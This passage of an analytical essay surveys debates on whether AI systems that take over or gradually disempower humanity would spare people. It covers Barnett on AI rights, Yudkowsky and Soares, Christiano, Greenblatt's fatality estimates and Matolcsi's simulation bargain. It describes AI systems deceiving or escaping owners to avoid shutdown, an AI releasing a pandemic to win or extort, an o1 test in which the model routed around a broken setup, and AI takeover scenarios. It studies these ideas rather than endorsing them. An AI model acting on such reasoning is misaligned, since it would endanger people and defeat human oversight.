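Barnett makes a related case for giving AIs legal rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). If its owners can shut it down at any time, an AI system with its own aims has good reason to deceive them or escape. If it could own property and make contracts, it could pursue those aims openly. Barnett imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If its abilities were roughly human, it would do better to buy paperclips than to steal them, because theft could get it deactivated.

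He draws on the legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026), whose *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Many small trades between humans and AIs would then give both sides a continuing reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein say that such rights are "not a panacea" and identify many ways conflict could still break out.

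An AI system's financial incentive to keep peace with humans depends on what they can sell. Suppose that trade with humans earns the system $10 million a year for 20 years, while a war offers it an even chance of $300 million or nothing. Peace is worth $200 million and war is worth $150 million on average, so the system trades. If machines later learn to do almost everything humans sell, trade might bring in only $1 million a year, or $20 million over the same period, and war would be worth more. Hanson and Assadi argue that a war would also disrupt business between the machines, and humans would then have to rely on that disruption to deter one.

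One commenter on Barnett's essay argued that rights don't remove the temptation to cheat. An AI system that gains from owning property might gain more by also secretly starting a pandemic, since AI systems don't get sick. Barnett answered that people with very different aims mostly live in peace. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who explains war between rational parties as a failure to reach a bargain that both would prefer. The commenter replied that the bargain here would be extortion, with humans paying not to be infected, and that the AI system could soon demand more. He also thought people obey the law largely because they badly want to fit in, and AI systems may not want that.

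Barnett's argument is strongest for AI systems weak enough to fear punishment. It applies less to the later period in which humans have nothing to trade and cannot enforce the law. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he describes a peaceful transition as one in which AI systems neither steal humanity's wealth nor heat the atmosphere until people die. Humans would survive such a transition, but his description assumes that AI systems would not do these things, which is the point in doubt.

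### Aristocrats and kings

Duvenaud responds to people who expect ownership to be enough with the example of the English aristocrats, who owned the land but mostly missed out on industrial wealth. He adds that kings once held absolute power and became figureheads. He fears that humans will become a "useless head of state" for a machine economy they don't understand.

Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owners could lose their position without theft. The most profitable assets may be new ones that today's owners don't hold, just as factories overtook farmland. Buying a little of everything wouldn't solve this, because outsiders find it hard to invest in young companies, and some need little outside money to grow. Managers also know far more about a business than its shareholders do. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz adds that if AI systems are allowed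 to own capital, they will earn the best returns and end up with all of it.

Even small losses add up if they are repeated. If humans lose 1% of their share of the world's wealth each time that wealth doubles, they have half their original share after 69 doublings. They still become richer, because their own wealth grows by 98% with every doubling. If they lose half their share each time, their wealth stays the same, and after ten doublings they have about a thousandth of their original share. They could then survive only if the cost of living didn't rise.

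Humans might avoid losing their wealth if AI systems managed it faithfully. A reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compared this to an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had their own share of the industrialists and workers, who were devoted to enriching the aristocrats. Bostrom agrees that humans could earn the same returns as machines if people had fully solved the problem of controlling AI.

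The aristocrats mostly survived, and some became industrialists. Duvenaud believes they ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, and Beren thinks many of their descendants live better than they would have without industry. Landowners did much worse where the law stopped protecting their property, as in Russia, where the Bolsheviks abolished private landed estates without compensation in 1917 and many nobles fled or died. Ruined nobles could still work, for example by driving taxis in Paris, but humans whose work was worth less than the food they needed would not have that option.

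Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever. He expects the early decades to be pleasant for most people and the danger to come later, once the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or power runs short. Beren likewise thinks humanity's long-term survival depends on how fiercely AI systems compete and how much they need the same resources as people. If AI systems found it easier to expand into space than to buy up farmland, a small human income could buy a lot.

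## Whether AI systems in power would choose to spare humans

If humans could no longer earn a living or defend their property, their survival would depend on what the AI systems in control wanted. Most writing on this question is about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose aims differ from those of the people they affect, and usually assumes they have already taken over by force. The arguments also apply to gradual disempowerment once humans can't provide for themselves. But a slow loss of influence might involve no fighting and might leave many AI systems competing with none in charge.

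### The case for extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence wouldn't have to hate humans to wipe them out. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". For example, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would leave the Earth to freeze. Soares has also argued that humans who built one superintelligence might build a rival, so the existing one would be safer without them. That motive would be weaker after gradual disempowerment, because people who had lost control of industry could hardly build a rival.

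Yudkowsky thinks an AI that doesn't care about humans won't leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth. He argues this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), in response to the common claim that the solar system is big enough for AI systems to leave the Earth alone. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

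The figures are right, but the conclusion is narrow, as Yudkowsky himself says, because Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. One reader objected that Arnault refuses such requests partly because billions of people could make them, whereas humanity needs only one Earth. Another reader replied that humans are just one of countless things an AI could spend resources on.

Keeping people alive could also take far less energy than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. If crops turned 1% of the light they received into food, feeding everyone would take about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the solar system hardly matters, because an AI could easily spare this much energy but would do so only if it cared about humans.

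He also doesn't expect AI systems to settle for a few gigawatts, because companies want AI that solves hard problems and replace systems that give up easily. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server that had failed to start. The model found another way into the test machinery, started a new copy of the server and had it print the answer. This is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but only weak evidence about whether a system would seek ever more energy for itself.

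In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would nearly always have a better way to get what it wants than using humans, and that it probably wouldn't care about them even slightly. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, they add that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking a deal. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* accepts that people might survive, but calls extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" and compares the book's title to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison.

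### How much kindness would be enough?

Paul Christiano challenged this near-certainty in a 2023 exchange with Soares. He measured an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weaker creatures get what they want, and he put the human share at more than a millionth. A millionth of world output is about $100 million a year, and people spend far more than that on conservation alone. People still kill cows, but they do so because they gain from it.

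Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that AI systems would not care enough about others to spend even a trillionth of their resources on them. He found that confidence strange because humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, are at least a million times kinder than that. He also noted that developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well, and argued that competition would barely select against giving up so small a share of resources. He conceded that long training on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

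In the same exchange, Christiano estimated that an AI takeover would have a roughly 50% chance of killing billions of people, though not necessarily everyone, through conflict or rapid industrial growth.

Soares agreed that people might have a good future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their wishes in exactly the right way. But he thought most ways an AI could care about people would go wrong. It might grant every wish literally, so that only the most careful people avoided harm. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's wishes might not let the baby grow up. An AI might also find something it liked better than ordinary humans. Soares said he might pay $5 to satisfy the wishes of every fish, but not if the money could instead help the fish grow into creatures capable of friendship. He has argued separately that an AI revising its own aims might discard a trace of kindness as an inconsistency.

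His answer is more convincing about how survivors would live than about whether anyone would survive. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, and an AI that gave people's wishes even a little weight would have to misread them badly to kill everyone. It could more easily keep people in conditions they hated, as in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario. Soares didn't give a firm probability and wasn't sure he would put it above 90%. He also tends to count people as dead if an AI destroys their bodies but keeps scans of their brains, which explains some of the disagreement.

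### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to quantify these possibilities in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Assuming that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power, he expects about half of all people to die on average and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

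Industrial growth is the largest source of danger in Greenblatt's estimate, because AI systems might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. He thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay this expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people in a shelter, and storing people as software might take only a trillionth of what the systems could reach. An AI with very little goodwill might therefore wreck the planet but keep a population alive in shelters.

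He thinks there is an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared slightly or because someone else paid them to. He also thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the systems were impatient or racing one another. That leaves a roughly 70% chance (85% times 80%) that a small motive exists and is enough. After adjusting for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want rapid growth, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%.

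The possibility that AI systems would actively want to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition, adds about 4 percentage points. The takeover itself could also kill people. For instance, an AI might release a pandemic to improve its chances of winning. The takeover adds a 5% chance of extinction if industry hasn't already killed everyone, and on average it would kill about a quarter of people.

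Without a violent takeover, the remaining figures would add up to about 19%. That is only a rough guide to gradual disempowerment, which might produce kinder AI systems or fiercer competition between them. The result also depends heavily on the 85%. One reader followed the same reasoning but put the chance of AI systems having any such motive at no more than 10–15%, mostly because of possible trade with aliens.

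### Sparing humans as a bet

An AI with no kindness might still spare humans if it thought someone would reward it for doing so. David Matolcsi sets out the best-developed version of this idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024).

In one argument that AI might spare humans, a civilisation that has kept control of its AI and spread through space runs many simulations of worlds about to build powerful AI. If a simulated AI takes over and leaves people in peace, the civilisation gives it ten real planets. Because the simulations are so realistic, an AI that takes over the actual Earth can't tell whether it is in one. If it spares humans, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated.

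Let p be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in a simulation that rewards mercy, R the value of the reward and C the value of what it gives up to spare humans. The AI expects to gain from sparing them if p × R is greater than C. If it would give up one planet and be rewarded with ten, p has to be above roughly 10%. For the same sacrifice at a p of one in a million, the reward would have to be worth more than a million planets.

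Waiting could mean losing much more than a planet, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that one galaxy in 5 billion is lost each year. If expanding alien civilisations also claim space, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100 million of everything reachable. He thinks future humans could offer one part in 10 million, which is again ten times the loss.

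Some writers describe the same bargain as a trade between worlds that never communicate, which philosophers call acausal trade. An AI that has taken over spares the humans in its world because it predicts that a civilisation elsewhere, which kept control of its own AI, will use some resources for the AI's aims in return. That civilisation does this because it predicts the AI's choice and wants the humans to live. Matolcsi thinks this trade is effectively the same as his proposal but finds simulations easier to reason about.

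Soares had argued against this kind of hope in his essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He wrote that an AI with the goal of making paperclips cooperates only when cooperation produces more paperclips, and that humans can't usually inspect its code well enough to know whether it would keep a bargain. He saw no particular reason for simulators to reward kindness to humans rather than effective pursuit of the AI's own goals. He also thought an AI could recognise the real world, because any simulation that present-day humans could run would contain far less computing power than the real world does.

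Matolcsi replies that the simulators would be descendants of a successful civilisation and would have enormous resources. They would obviously be interested in worlds like their own past, and at least some would probably want to save people like their ancestors.

In later comments, Soares questioned whether enough successful civilisations exist to pay. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics hold that the world constantly branches, so humanity might keep control of AI in some branches and lose it in others. But if success depends on 75 lucky coin flips, humanity succeeds in only about one branch in 40 billion trillion. Soares thought the survivors in those branches would struggle to buy even one star for the rest, and might prefer to spend their resources at home. Matolcsi doubted that the odds were so bad. He suggested counting branches from 200 years ago, since a civilisation that began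 much like this one might have handled AI better. He also promised to pay for such simulations himself if he gets the chance.

Matolcsi accepts that his scheme might not prevent mass death. He would give ten planets to an AI that left everyone alone, but would still give two to an AI that preserved only some free human population. An AI that expected to win by bombing a country would probably still bomb it, because control of the universe is worth more than the planets it would lose. It might also refuse to take the idea of simulators seriously. Matolcsi says he wrote mainly to give a future AI evidence that people would really run such simulations. He also concludes that his argument is a fairly strong case against being more than 80% sure that AI will kill everyone.

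Matolcsi's proposal also fits gradual disempowerment less well than a quick takeover, because it requires the AI to commit to protecting humans before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If humans lost influence over decades, AI systems could be far beyond that stage before anyone's survival depended on them. An AI that had made no commitment by then could check whether its world was real before killing anyone.

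### Gorillas and ants

In his book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares humanity's position to that of gorillas. He told the NZ Herald that the apes have "essentially no future" beyond what humans allow. The comparison is good evidence that a species can lose all control over its future without immediately dying out, since gorillas still exist even though they can't buy land or threaten anyone.

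However, gorillas had no part in designing humans, whereas people are designing AI systems and can try to make them care about humans. Evolution also gave humans a good deal of sympathy for other mammals, and nobody knows whether training will give AI systems anything similar. Humans have also been unable to use all the sunlight that reaches gorillas' forests. Gorillas have survived alongside people who were mostly indifferent to them and busy elsewhere, but an AI economy might eventually have a use for every part of the planet.

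Other writers say that AI systems wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do useful work for people. She estimates that a million ants would work for about $5 worth of food a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. They could also clear pipes, watch for leaks or leave people's kitchens. People don't hire ants because they can't explain the job or the pay to them. AI systems can talk to humans, so they wouldn't face that obstacle.

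Grace concedes that humans may one day have less to offer AI systems than ants could offer people. Humans could still agree to move out of the way, which might take fewer of the AI systems' resources than fighting them would. That could leave a marginal population on land the AI systems had no use for. Such an agreement wouldn't protect people if the AI systems needed all the land or could remove them using almost no resources. Ordinary trade and legal rights depend on humans having more to offer than their agreement to move.

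### When many AI systems compete

These writers conclude that sparing humans would take a tiny share of an AI's resources because they compare what humans need with a whole star or billions of galaxies. The share would be much larger in an economy still mostly on Earth. Crops cover about 12% of the world's land, and an AI firm that left good farmland alone might give up a substantial part of its income. Small amounts of goodwill would therefore matter least in the early years of the machine economy, when competition over land and energy could be fierce. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which predicts that AI systems will probably care enough to let humans live well on relatively few resources, likewise places the remaining danger of extinction in the transition.

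Whether a few kind AI systems could protect humans would depend on whether the others respected agreements. Suppose saving humanity takes a billionth of all resources and kind systems own 1% of them. They could fund it with a ten-millionth of their wealth, and the other systems would only have to accept the payment. In this case competition among AI systems helps humans, because one rich and sympathetic system is enough to save everyone.

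If nobody enforces agreements, a kind AI can't keep a river clean just by not polluting it, because another AI might. It would have to defend humans against every system that wanted their land or water, and the effort might leave it too weak to survive. This is one of the situations in which Greenblatt expects a small motive to fail. A war between rival systems could also kill humans even if none of the systems wanted that. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* treats failed bargaining between AI systems as an existential risk in itself. More advanced systems might be better at reaching agreements than human governments are, but their agreements would protect humans only if at least one party asked for that.

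Some gorilla populations have collapsed while others have recovered. Governments and charities have long wanted to save the Grauer's gorillas of eastern Congo, but the population fell from about 17,000 in the 1990s to fewer than 7,000 as war and small-scale mining brought armed men who hunted them for meat. In the nearby Virunga mountains, where rangers patrol the parks and tourists pay to visit, the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016.
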